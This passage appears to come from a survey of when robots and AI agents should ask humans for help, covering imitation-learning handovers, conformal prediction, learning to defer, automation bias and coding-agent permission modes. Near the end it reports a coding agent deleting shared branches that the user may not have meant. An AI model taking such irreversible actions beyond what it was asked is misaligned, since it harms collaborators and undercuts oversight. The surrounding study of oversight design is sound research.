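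In some situations, the robot keeps asking for help however much it learns. If an obstacle can be passed on either side, a teacher will sometimes go left and sometimes right. The robot treats this variation as ambiguity and asks again, even though either side is fine. Chernova and Veloso later extended the method to represent such choices explicitly.

### Predicting disagreement with the teacher

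Zhang and Cho's method, SafeDAgger, trains a second network to predict whether the driving policy is about to deviate from what the teacher would do. If the network predicts a large deviation, the teacher drives. Like the Electric Elves' second decision tree, the network is a separate model that controls the handover, but it predicts a mistake, whereas the tree predicted whether the user would give permission.

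In the racing simulator, a deviation counted as large if the steering differed by more than 0.05 (a squared difference of 0.0025) on a scale from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right). Only the situations that the second network flagged became new training examples, so the teacher labeled far fewer situations than DAgger requires, and the policy trained mainly on those that were difficult for it.

With this safeguard, a policy trained only on demonstrations drove the test tracks perfectly, with the teacher in control 7.1% of the time on an empty road and 10.8% in traffic. After three rounds of SafeDAgger, the policy could also drive perfectly by itself. However, the teacher was a program that had full knowledge of the simulated road and could take over instantly. In one run, Zhang and Cho had the network predict deviations a second ahead and got similar results. A second of warning is closer to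 what a human driver would need, though someone reading email may well need longer.

The size of a disagreement between a robot and its teacher is a poor measure of danger. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018) argue in *EnsembleDAgger* that any single limit on it is too strict when the robot is far from danger and too loose when it is close. A car in the middle of an empty road can safely steer a little differently from its teacher, but the same difference beside a wall may cause a crash.

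### Disagreement among several models

Menda and colleagues add a signal they call doubt, which measures how much several networks disagree. The robot trains these networks on the same demonstrations, starting each from different random values. The networks tend to agree in situations with many examples, but their answers vary more where the data doesn't constrain them.

For example, five networks might propose steering angles of 0.08, 0.09, 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12. The average is 0.10 and the standard deviation is 0.014. In an unfamiliar place, they might propose −0.4, −0.2, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.5. The average is again 0.10, but the standard deviation is 0.36, so the robot should let the teacher drive.

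EnsembleDAgger lets the robot act only if its doubt is low (the doubt rule) and its proposed action is close to the teacher's (the disagreement rule). Menda and colleagues compared the two rules on a simulated pendulum that the robot had to balance upright. Under the doubt rule, the robot acted in situations close to the demonstrations. Under the disagreement rule, it also acted in scattered and often dangerous situations where its untrained guess happened to match the teacher's action. In a second test, with a simulated running robot, the doubt rule produced better learners for the same loss of performance during training.

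*CubeDAgger* (2025) describes the second condition as requiring the expert to provide an action at every step. This avoids any delay when control switches between the robot and the expert, but it saves the expert no effort. A robot that used only its own uncertainty could leave the expert free until it needed help.

Menda and colleagues use doubt, which measures how unfamiliar a situation is, as a proxy for danger. They reason that experts avoid danger, so situations that resemble the demonstrations should be safe. They acknowledge that this fails at bottlenecks, where the expert has to pass close to danger to finish the task. For example, a robot that feeds someone brings the fork near the person's mouth in every demonstration. Its networks may all output similar actions there, so doubt may be low even though a small error could hurt the person.

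### Novelty and risk, within a budget

In *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), the robot hands over to a person when either novelty or risk is too high. Novelty is the disagreement among several networks, as in EnsembleDAgger. Risk is one minus the estimated chance that the robot will complete the task from its current situation, where slower success counts for less. The robot learns to estimate this chance from records of which situations led to success.

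The user sets a limit on how often the robot may interrupt, and the robot works out the thresholds from it. If the limit is 1%, the robot sets each threshold so that 1% of the situations it has visited exceed that threshold. The robot takes control back more cautiously than it gives it up, waiting until its risk falls below the median and its proposed actions are close to the person's. This makes interventions longer but less frequent, which helps if switching control takes more effort than the steering itself.

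In the main test, a simulated arm had to pick up a ring and thread it over a peg. Hoque and colleagues also tested versions with only one of the signals, and a method in which the person watches and decides when to step in:

| What triggers the handover | Success alone | Success with help | Human actions per training episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted disagreement (SafeDAgger) | 24 of 100 | 17 of 20 | 19.8 |
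| Novelty only | 49 of 100 | 18 of 20 | 7.8 |
| Risk only | 49 of 100 | 12 of 20 | 35.1 |
| Novelty or risk (ThriftyDAgger) | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 | 43.6 |
| The person's own judgment | 57 of 100 | 20 of 20 | 20.3 |

The combination did best, even against a person who chose when to intervene. But ThriftyDAgger also collected the most human actions, more than five times as many as novelty alone, so some of its advantage may come from having more examples. The results for trained robots that still received help are better evidence for the trigger itself. Those robots succeeded every time, whether ThriftyDAgger or the person decided when to intervene, with about the same number of interventions.

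Hoque and colleagues then asked ten people to supervise three simulated robots while playing a memory game. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 9.2 tasks on average and the participants found 33.0 pairs of cards. With the next best method that let the robots ask, the averages were 5.1 tasks and 20.9 pairs. When the participants watched all three robots continuously, without playing the game, the robots also completed only 5.1 tasks. This is one of the clearer results in favor of robots that ask, since the robots completed more tasks with occasional attention at well-chosen moments than with constant attention.

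A budget controls how often the robot interrupts but doesn't ensure that it is safe. If a fifth of its situations are risky, a robot with a 1% budget asks about only the riskiest of them. The budget is also approximate. In the ring task, 1.15% of steps triggered a handover for novelty and 0.79% for risk, so the total was almost twice the stated 1%. Because risk is only the chance of failure, dropping the ring counts the same as breaking the arm. An expected-utility rule would distinguish them, but someone would have to specify how bad each failure is.

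### Learning how much independence a person will allow

In all these methods, either the robot or the teacher is in control. Basich et al. (2022) observe that many advanced AI systems are at best semi-autonomous, because they operate by themselves only under certain conditions and otherwise need a person. Their approach, competence-aware systems, gives the robot intermediate options. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (2020) describes a robot that learns from experience how independently it can act in each situation. It has four levels of autonomy:

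- a person performs the action;
- the robot proposes the action and waits for approval;
- the robot acts while a person watches and can override it;
- the robot acts alone.

The second and third levels produce feedback, from which the robot learns how likely a person is to approve or override a given action in a given situation. It uses these probabilities to plan both what to do and at which level to do it. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (2020) defines the problem as finding the plan with the lowest expected cost without ever using a level that the robot's "autonomy profile" rules out for a given situation and action.

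Suppose a delivery robot needs 5 seconds to open a door, 10 seconds to get an answer to a request for approval, and 60 seconds if a person has to come and open the door. If the person approves nine times in ten, asking first takes an average of 10 + 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 60 = 20.5 seconds, much less than the 60 seconds needed if the robot calls the person at once. If the person approves only one time in ten, asking first takes an average of 64.5 seconds, so the robot should call the person at once. Asking first saves time only when the approval rate is above about 18%.

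A competence-aware robot learns from people's refusals that it isn't competent at an action, such as opening a door, and plans to avoid it. It may even choose a longer route with no doors. An agent that asks whenever it is unsure would instead treat a predictable refusal as a reason to ask again.

The same feedback can reveal a gap in the robot's model. If a person approves half the robot's requests to open doors, the robot probably doesn't represent some difference between them, such as whether it can push them or has to pull them. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* uses feedback to find missing features like this, so that the robot can become independent with one kind of door and keep asking about the other. The trial period that Milli and colleagues proposed also detects missing features, but the robot then obeys every order.

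These methods assume that people's responses show what the robot is competent to do. But a person who dislikes waiting may approve actions too easily, and one who is nervous around robots may override actions that would have worked. The robot treats both responses as evidence about its competence. At the highest level of autonomy, it gets no routine feedback, so it has the same problem as a calendar agent whose user has stopped checking the log.

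### Asking when several actions are plausible

Language models now let a robot get a reasonable plan for many household tasks without any demonstrations, but the robot still needs to detect when the plan is doubtful. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a method that uses conformal prediction to form a set of actions that contains the right one with a chosen probability. The robot asks for help when the set contains more than one action.

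A person tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. KnowNo proceeds as follows:

1. The language model writes four possible next actions, labeled A to D. The software adds option E, "an option not listed here".
2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right. The probabilities it gives to the five letters serve as confidences.
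3. The robot keeps every option whose confidence reaches a threshold.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it shows the remaining options to the person, who picks one or stops the robot.

The multiple-choice format avoids a bias toward short answers. A sentence's probability is the product of the probabilities of its parts, so a longer description of the same action would score lower.

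The threshold in the third step comes from calibration cases in which a person has marked the right option. Each case gets a score of 1 minus the model's confidence in the right option, so a high score means the model did badly. With *N* cases and a permitted failure rate of ε, the robot sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the one in position (*N* + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.

With 19 cases and a 90% target, the cutoff is the 18th smallest score, because (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18. If the three highest scores are 0.62, 0.70 and 0.91, the cutoff is 0.70, and the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 1 − 0.70 = 0.30. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.46 and the metal bowl 0.38, both remain and the robot asks. If the person had said "plastic bowl" and the model gave that option 0.88, only that option would remain and the robot would act.

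This works because the new case is a draw from the same source as the 19 old ones. If all 20 scores are different, the new one is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20. It has an 18 in 20 chance of being among the 18 lowest, in which case the right option is in the set. This holds even if the model's confidences are inaccurate, but a 90% target needs at least 9 old cases and a 95% target at least 19. With fewer, the robot has to keep every option.

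### What the guarantee covers

The 90% is an average over calibration sets as well as new cases, so the threshold from a particular set of 19 cases may do worse. About 8% of such sets give a threshold that keeps the right option among the robot's candidates less than 80% of the time. Ren and colleagues therefore used 400 calibration cases and tightened the threshold, so that the target holds with 99% probability for the calibration set they drew. Labeling 400 cases took about an hour and a half for single decisions and four hours for tasks with several steps.

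The guarantee is also an average over tasks, so it can hide poor results in one kind of task, as a pooled track record can. More importantly, the target applies to the robot and the person together, so it isn't a do-it threshold, and the robot may be much less reliable when it acts alone. With the threshold of 0.30, a robot acts without asking if its best option has a confidence of 0.35 and every other option is below 0.30. In tests with a mobile robot in an office kitchen, the robot asked in 67% of cases, and its plan was right in 87% of all cases. If every wrong plan came from the cases it decided alone, it was wrong in 39% of those. The true figure may be lower, because a plan can also be wrong when the robot asks but leaves out the right option.

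In these kitchen tests, the plans met the 85% target, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks. KnowNo's guarantee holds only if the robot can carry out the actions it proposes, the text description of the scene is right, and the person answers faithfully.

Like the threshold guarantees described earlier, it assumes that new cases come from the same source as the calibration cases. If the robot moves to a kitchen where the model scores the right option below 0.30 in three cases out of ten, the right option is in the set only 70% of the time. The threshold stays the same, and nothing alerts the robot to the drop.

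A task with several steps breaks this assumption even in a familiar kitchen, because each action affects what the robot faces next. KnowNo therefore treats a whole task as one calibration case, scored by the lowest confidence that the model gave to a right action at any step. A threshold low enough to include that action also includes the right actions at the other steps. In 50 trials of sorting toy food, with a target of 75%, the plans were right in 76% of trials, and the robot completed 74%, compared with 38% without help. But it asked for help in 58% of the steps and 92% of the trials, so the person was seldom free to do anything else.

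A simpler method collects the model's most likely options until their total confidence reaches a fixed level. When this method was adjusted to give equally good plans, the robot asked for help in 72% of the steps when sorting food and in 81% of the kitchen tasks. Conformal prediction therefore moderately reduced the number of questions. Its greater advantage is that the user can choose a success rate and the plans will roughly match it, whichever model is used. When Ren and colleagues replaced Google's PaLM 2 with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which had a strong bias toward options D and E, the plans still met the target, but the robot asked for help in 86% of cases.

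KnowNo learns when to ask but doesn't change the planner. The robot uses a person's answer only for the current task, so it will ask the same question the next time the task comes up. Chernova and Veloso's simulated car, by contrast, learned from every answer.

### Newer methods in 2025 and 2026

Recent work tries to reduce unnecessary questions and to cover the robot's movements as well as its plans.

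*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) traces many unnecessary questions to poor confidence scores. Conformal prediction can compensate for poor scores only by making the sets of options larger, so the robot asks too often. In the paper's system, a policy proposes several movements, a learned model of the world predicts where each would lead, and software describes the outcomes in words. A vision-language model, which handles both images and text, then judges the outcomes.

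The method estimates what the person wants separately from which behavior would achieve it, whereas a single score combines the two. In one example, the robot must insert a block into a hole, and every movement it proposes ends in the back right hole. A model that only compares the proposed movements will be confident because they all agree. If the model first estimates what the person might want, and assigns equal probability to the left and right holes, its confidence in the right-hand hole should be only 50%.

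This separation made the scores considerably better calibrated, even before the conformal step, and worked better than having the model reason in writing before it answered. The robot asked for help less often, and its sets of options still usually contained the right one. The separation also affects what kind of help is useful. If the person wants the left hole and the robot can't make that movement, a spoken answer isn't enough and someone has to show the robot how. This brings back the demonstrations that KnowNo had left out.

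*INSIGHT* (2025) looks for signs of trouble while the robot is moving. It works with vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. Such a model can produce its movements as a series of tokens, small units like the word pieces of a language model, and it assigns probabilities to the alternatives for each token. INSIGHT trains a second network to predict whether the robot needs help, based on how the uncertainty changes from token to token. For example, a brief rise as the gripper closes might be normal, while a steady increase might mean that the robot has lost hold of the object.

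The most reliable version learned from detailed labels, but coarser labels were a practical substitute where detailed ones would take too much work. INSIGHT used conformal prediction as a baseline, and its results suggest that methods for long movements need to account for the order of events. But its network gives no guarantee like KnowNo's and has to learn to recognize trouble from examples.

*Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* (2026) returns to how much a robot has to ask. Its robot must find an object that a person has described, and gives each region of the camera image a probability of containing it. One version forms a conformal set of regions and asks the person about them one at a time until it finds the object. If the set contains three cups with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, the robot needs 1.5 questions on average, assuming that it starts with the most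 likely cup and infers the third if the person rules out the first two.

Another version plans ahead and weighs the information it would gain from each action against a penalty for acting or asking. If something hides part of a cup, this robot can compare the effort of moving the object aside with the disruption of interrupting the person. A conformal set can't include that comparison, because its only setting is the failure rate, which someone has to choose by hand. However, the planning version, like Friday's planner, needs a model of what each action will do and a penalty for every question.

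## Does the person decide better in the cases that are handed over?

A handover improves a decision only if the person does better in that case than the agent would have. Suppose an agent takes 80% of decisions itself and gets 95% of them right. It would get only 60% of the rest right, so it hands those to a person who is right 85% of the time overall. If the person is also right in 85% of these cases, the team gets 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 85 = 93% of all decisions right. But the agent hands over the cases it finds hard, and the person may find them hard too. If the person gets 65% of them right, the team scores 89%, barely more than the 88% the agent would have scored alone. If the person gets 55% right, the team scores 87%, which is worse than the agent alone.

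Friday's planner and KnowNo's guarantee both assume that the person answers correctly. This assumption is fairly safe when the question is what the user would like for lunch, but less safe for questions whose answers don't depend on the user's wishes, such as whether they will reach a meeting by three o'clock.

### Cases that are hard for both

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, studied photos from automatic cameras in the Serengeti, many of which show no animal. A model sorted the photos and handed over the 1% it was least suited to judge. The researchers then asked 198 people online to judge 80 of the handed-over photos, chosen so that the model was right on exactly half of them. Without any information from the model, participants were right 58.4% of the time. Volunteers who had earlier labeled a much broader set of the project's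 photos were right 96.1% of the time.

The participants and the model tended to fail on the same photos. When participants didn't see the model's prediction, they were right about 66.3% of the photos the model had classified correctly, but only 50.5% of those it had got wrong, which is no better than chance. The model was right about 57.7% of all the photos it handed over. If people classified these photos with the same two accuracy rates, they would get about 60% right, so the handover would improve accuracy very little.

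*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, reports a more encouraging result. People and an AI system checked the factual accuracy of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. The system judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of usable judgments that agreed. It handed over the 280 sentences on which its confidence was 62% or less. People judged 71.3% of these correctly, compared with 60.5% for the system. This raised the team's accuracy to 89.3%, from 87.7% for the system alone. If people had been as accurate on these sentences as they were overall (80.6%), the team would have reached 90.6%.

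The "person" in this team was a majority vote of about five raters per sentence, and individual raters were right only 75.1% of the time overall. Jain and colleagues picked the 62% threshold because it gave some of the best results on these same sentences, though a range of other thresholds also beat the system alone.

People had less to add on harder questions. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), Xu, Dahmani and colleagues compared over 420 people with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on tasks ranging from graduate-level science to spotting deception. People did worse than the model on the questions where it was least confident.

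| Study | AI, all cases | People, all cases | AI, low-confidence cases | People, low-confidence cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bondi and colleagues | 97.2% | 96.1% | 50% (by design) | 58.4% |
| Jain and colleagues | 87.7% | 80.6% | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| Xu and colleagues | 68.9% | 49.9% | 37.7% | 28.4% |

In Xu and colleagues' study, the best way of dividing the questions between people and the model by confidence gave an accuracy of 69.3%, 0.4 points above the model alone. The study was far too small to distinguish a gain of that size from chance. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so even perfect handovers would have raised accuracy to no more than about 78%. On the deception tasks, where people's accuracy was closest to the model's, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. The participants were not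 experts, and specialists would probably have helped more on the science questions.

Whether the person decides better depends on whether they know something the agent doesn't. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) analyzes people who don't account for how much their information overlaps with the AI's. If the overlap is severe, relying on the AI alone becomes the best option as soon as it is more capable than the person. A calendar user can add a lot by knowing that a client is about to cancel a contract, however good the agent is at predicting delays, but not by looking at the same map and clock as the agent.

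### Comparing the agent's error with the person's

An agent can learn to estimate both its own chance of being right and the person's. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, called this learning to defer. In one of their examples, a model is bad at detecting a type of melanoma that lacks pigment, so a rule based on uncertainty would send these cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at this, the model should decide despite its uncertainty.

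Let *x* be the situation, *y* the right answer and *m* the person's decision. The agent learns two functions together: *h*(*x*) is its own answer, and *r*(*x*) is 1 if it hands the case over and 0 if it doesn't. In the version that Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, analyze, the loss to minimize is

L(*h*, *r*) = E[ (1 − *r*(*x*)) · 1{*h*(*x*) ≠ *y*} + *r*(*x*) · 1{*m* ≠ *y*} ]

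Here 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise, so L is the team's error rate. In the opening example, if the person decides 65% of the hard cases correctly, L is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 35% = 11%.

The best rule is to hand over a case if the person's probability of being right, P(*m* = *y* | *x*), is at least as high as the probability that the agent's best answer is right. If each question to the person carries a penalty, the person's probability must be higher by at least that penalty. Chow's rule is a special case of this rule. Madras and colleagues prove that if the person is equally reliable in every case, learning to defer reduces to rejecting cases at a fixed penalty.

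Training a neural network directly on this loss is impractical. Training adjusts the network's parameters in small steps to lower the loss. But L counts mistakes, and a small step usually changes no decision, so the count stays the same and gives no indication of which way to adjust the parameters. Researchers therefore train on a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss.

Mozannar and Sontag's substitute treats "hand over" (written ⊥) as one more possible answer. The network divides a total of 1 among all the answers, giving a share *q* to each, and training minimizes

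−log *q*(*y*) − 1{*m* = *y*} log *q*(⊥)

The first term rewards a large share for the right answer. The second rewards a large share for handing over, but only in examples where the person was right. At the minimum, each ordinary answer's share is its probability divided by 1 + P(*m* = *y* | *x*), and the share for handing over is P(*m* = *y* | *x*) divided by the same number. The best choice therefore always has the largest share. If the agent's best answer has a probability of 60% and the person is right 65% of the time, the shares are 0.36 and 0.39, so the agent hands over. If the person is right only 55% of the time, the shares are 0.39 and 0.35, so the agent decides.

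This guarantee assumes a model flexible enough to represent any rule. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) notes that when the model is more restricted, training with several of the substitute losses is not guaranteed to find a perfect solution, even if the model can represent one.

A limited model also benefits from learning both functions together. Suppose a simple calendar model can learn to handle either team meetings or client meetings well, but not both. If the user is reliable about client meetings, the model should specialize in team meetings. A model trained without regard to the user would be fitted to both kinds and might handle neither well.

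Learning to defer needs the right answer for each training example as well as the person's decision. A calendar agent normally has only the decision and treats it as the right answer, so the user never appears to be wrong. The agent would then hand over every decision if there were no penalty for asking, or only those below a confidence threshold if each question carried a fixed penalty. To learn where its user makes mistakes, it needs an outside check, such as whether the user arrived on time or later had to reverse a delay.

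### A person whose accuracy changes

Most work on learning to defer assumes that the person's reliability stays the same. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026), for example, explicitly excludes changes in expert behavior from its analysis. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists whose reliability changed during the morning. They correctly judged 82.7% of healthy mammograms healthy in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. A model that is right about 77% of healthy mammograms should hand them over in the early morning and keep them in the late morning.

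Mou and colleagues give the network a running record of whether the person's recent decisions were right, so that it can detect a decline in accuracy. Their method beat ordinary learning to defer on image classification, chest X-rays and hate speech. The experts were simulated, although some of their declines followed the accuracy of real people who had labeled images. Simulated experts have been common in this field since Madras and colleagues' first experiments. They are useful for testing whether an algorithm can exploit a known pattern of mistakes, but they can't react to being handed a case.

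### How a handover changes the person's judgment

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated suggestion even when it is wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) measured it in 259 clinicians who decided how to treat written cases of acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, or any combination, and each condition required its own treatment. Some clinicians saw a model's prediction for every condition. For others, the message "the model defers to you" replaced the predictions that a filter had flagged as probably wrong.

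For the flagged predictions, the results were:

| What clinicians saw | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI at all | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The prediction, usually wrong | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| The message that the model defers | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding bad predictions recovered some of the lost accuracy, and the remaining difference from 62% could be due to chance. But the increase in missed treatments was statistically significant. Clinicians may have taken the message as a sign that the condition was absent, although they had to confirm beforehand that they understood it didn't mean this. Missed treatments rose by only 2 points among clinicians who had used decision-support software before, compared with 13 among the rest, so training might help.

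The same kind of message helped in Bondi and colleagues' experiment. Participants who were told that the model had deferred, but didn't see its prediction, were right 61.9% of the time instead of 58.4%, perhaps because they concentrated harder. They had one question per photo, whereas the clinicians saw predictions for a patient's other conditions next to the missing one, which may have drawn their attention to those conditions.

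A person may also get too little context to answer well. Xu and colleagues had a model split questions into smaller ones and pass the ones it was unsure about to people. This helped with long texts and factual searches but not with spotting deception. Given a conversation about gardening in which an AI might be deceiving someone, the model produced subtasks about gardening, and participants never got a subtask about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. A calendar agent makes the same mistake if it asks "Is 3:15 free?" when the person needs to decide whether to keep the client waiting.

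The mix of cases also matters. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) found in *Too Much of the Same* that agents hand over rare kinds of cases disproportionately often. In a set of chest X-rays, three standard methods handed over 10% of all cases but 38% to 48% of the rarer class.

They then asked 226 people to classify 150 galaxies as smooth or not smooth. Participants who saw equal numbers of each were right 75% of the time. Accuracy was 65% when 90% of the galaxies were smooth and 66% when 10% were. The drop came from errors on the more common type. In the mostly smooth set, participants correctly classified 62% of the smooth galaxies and 86% of the others, so they called only about 57% of the galaxies smooth when 90% were. Pesenti and colleagues suspect that people expect a more even mix and start to doubt themselves after a run of identical answers. Similarly, a user whose agent asks only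 about meetings that should be cancelled might start keeping some of them.

### Does the person lose practice?

If the agent handles most cases, the person gets less practice and may become worse at the decisions that remain. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI software marks possible growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers. The doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the centers introduced the software, and in 22.4% of those they did without it in the months afterward.

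The decline remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they compared two periods rather than two randomly chosen groups of doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that seasonal variation, changes in the mix of patients or a general trend could also explain the decline.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used similar software. The experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of colonoscopies before and 27.2% after. The less experienced doctors did better while they had the software, but their results afterwards were not significantly different from before.

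These studies don't flatly contradict each other. The Norwegian results for experienced doctors are still compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%. The Polish doctors alternated between days with and without the software, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, and people may pay less attention on an unassisted day if they expect help the next day. Loss of skill is therefore a real possibility but not established. Neither study tested an agent that handles the easy cases alone, which would reduce doctors' practice much more than software that analyses the same images they are viewing.

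### When the agent trains on its own suggestions

An agent that learns from its user's decisions has a further problem if its suggestions influence them. Suppose a user would choose a delay in 70% of cases of some kind, and the agent suggests a delay every time. The user considers the question properly in some cases and simply approves in the others. If *a* is the share approved without thought and *p* is the share in which the user would really choose a delay, the agent records a delay in this share of cases:

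*a* + (1 − *a*)*p*

Suppose the user would choose to delay these meetings in 70% of cases. If they approve half the suggestions without thought, the recorded approval rate is 85%. If they approve four in five without thought, it is 94%, and an agent that acts on its own above a 90% threshold will start delaying these meetings, including in the 30% of cases where the user wouldn't have chosen a delay. With four in five approved without thought, the recorded rate would be 86% even if the user would choose a delay in only 30% of cases.

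Collecting more examples doesn't help, because the agent is partly training on its own output and the share in the record settles at 94%, not 70%. The lower bounds described earlier will then make the rule look reliable, since they measure how often the user approves.

A considered approval can also be misleading, because a user who would prefer ten minutes may accept a suggested fifteen as good enough. Some of PTIME's users may have accepted suggestions for this reason.

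Bondi and colleagues found that participants agreed with the model 8 percentage points more often when they saw its prediction. The increase was 11.6 points when they were unsure of their own judgment and 4.5 points when they were confident. If users are unsure about the same cases as the agent, its suggestions will distort their recorded decisions most in the cases it hands over.

Influenced answers are also less useful for correcting the agent. When Xu and colleagues showed people the model's two most likely answers, accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model had got right but by only 5.3 points on those it had got wrong, and the smaller rise could be due to chance. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) likewise found that people made errors more like the model's when it assisted them. The off-switch game's argument for deferring is also weaker when answers are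 influenced, because it depends on the agent learning something new from the person's answer.

### Getting independent answers

The simplest remedy is to ask before showing a suggestion. The calendar agent would ask "What should I do about the 3 p.m. meeting?" instead of "Shall I delay it by fifteen minutes?" Jain and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people relied less on bad advice if they had to decide before seeing it. In Bondi and colleagues' experiment, hiding the prediction raised accuracy from 57.8% to 60.2%. The agent can still show its suggestion afterward, as long as it stores the person's first answer as the training example.

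This takes the user more effort than approving a suggestion, so an agent might do it for only a random sample of questions. The sample would also show how much the suggestions influence the user. If the user approves 94% of suggested delays but chooses a delay only 70% of the time without a suggestion, the agent should learn from the choices made without a suggestion. Similarly, at the Polish centers, the date determined at random whether the software was on, so Budzyń and colleagues could see what doctors did without it.

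Another option is to show people evidence without a conclusion. Jain and colleagues tested ten forms of assistance on the handed-over sentences. When people saw the system's verdict, explanation and confidence, they relied on it too much. Showing only search results and selected quotations helped when the system was right and did no harm when it was wrong. This raised the team's accuracy from 89.3% to 91.3%, the strongest result here with real people, but the benefit may not last. As raters gained practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and the more leading forms of assistance made their judgments worse. The calendar agent could similarly show the user's location, the travel time and the list of people waiting, without suggesting a decision.

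None of this helps with the decisions the agent makes alone. A language model that passes questions to human experts, as in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), likewise gets their feedback only on the cases it hands over, and only after a delay. The random audits suggested earlier, in which the agent occasionally asks a person about a confident decision, provide some of the missing feedback.

Suppose the agent in the opening example makes 100 decisions, keeping 80 and handing over 20. Its own answer is right in 60% of the handed-over cases, so without audits its accuracy would appear to be 60%. If it also audits one in ten of the cases it keeps by asking a person, it gets eight more answers, which show that it is right in about 95% of those cases. A plain average over the 28 answers would be 70%. Each audited case stands for ten, so the agent should count it ten times, which gives the correct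 figure of 88%. It should use the same weights when it relearns its rules, or the hard cases will have too much influence on them.

Audits might also keep the user in practice and make the mix of questions less lopsided, though these benefits are less certain.

An audit must not reveal what the agent would do, because the user may simply approve it if they see it. The user's answer can also be wrong. The person in the opening example gets 85% of all cases right and 65% of the hard ones, so they get 90% of the easy ones right. If there are two possible answers and the agent and the person make mistakes independently, they will agree on only 86% of the easy cases, even though the agent gets 95% of them right. When they disagree, the agent should check what happened afterward where it can, instead of automatically counting the disagreement as its own mistake.

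When several people are available, the agent can also ask more than one. Majority votes were 5.5 points more accurate than individual raters in Jain and colleagues' study and 6.4 points more accurate in Xu and colleagues'. A calendar agent usually has only one user, but a hospital or a company could reserve second opinions for cases where one person does no better than the agent.

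## How do language-model agents decide when to ask in 2026?

Much of the evidence on current practice comes from coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which use a language model to edit files and run commands on a user's computer. One task can involve hundreds of actions, so a user who had to approve each one would have little time for anything else.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user telling an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on the same code. Some branches exist only on the user's computer, and others are on a server that colleagues share. The agent listed the shared branches and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern. The user may have meant only the ones on their own computer.

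Any of four triggers could have made the agent ask first:

| Trigger | The agent asks before deleting if... | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed permission list | the command isn't on a list of allowed commands | Manual mode in Claude Code, default mode in Codex |
| Judgment of risk | the deletion is hard to undo or affects other people | Auto mode in Claude Code, Auto-review in Codex |
| Uncertainty about the task | it is unsure which branches the user means | Claude Code's own questions to its user, KnowNo |
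| Past approvals | the user hasn't allowed similar deletions before | Friday's second decision tree |

Only uncertainty about the task works like the calendar agents' do-it threshold. A permission list or a risk check can stop an agent that is sure what to do. They may also fail to stop an agent that is unsure. For example, an agent that can't tell which of two page designs the user wants can build either one without running a forbidden or risky command.

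### Lists that users widen

An agent can follow a permission list without estimating anything. In manual mode, Claude Code reads and searches files freely but asks before it runs commands or changes files. Codex works in a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer. As Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues explain in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (2026), its default mode lets it read files, edit those in certain folders and run local commands. It needs the user's approval for anything else, even a routine network request.

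OpenAI's own engineers also use a list of websites, according to *Running Codex safely*. Codex may visit expected sites, can't visit certain others, and needs approval for unfamiliar ones. This is a crude test for novelty, similar in purpose to Chernova and Veloso's distance test, except that a person decides in advance which sites count as familiar.

Lists are easy to inspect, and they work the same however confident the agent is. But they can't separate harmless uses of a command from harmful ones, so the agent asks many needless questions, and users respond by widening the lists. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let it run shell commands without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% had rules that allowed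 nearly as much, such as anything that runs through Python.

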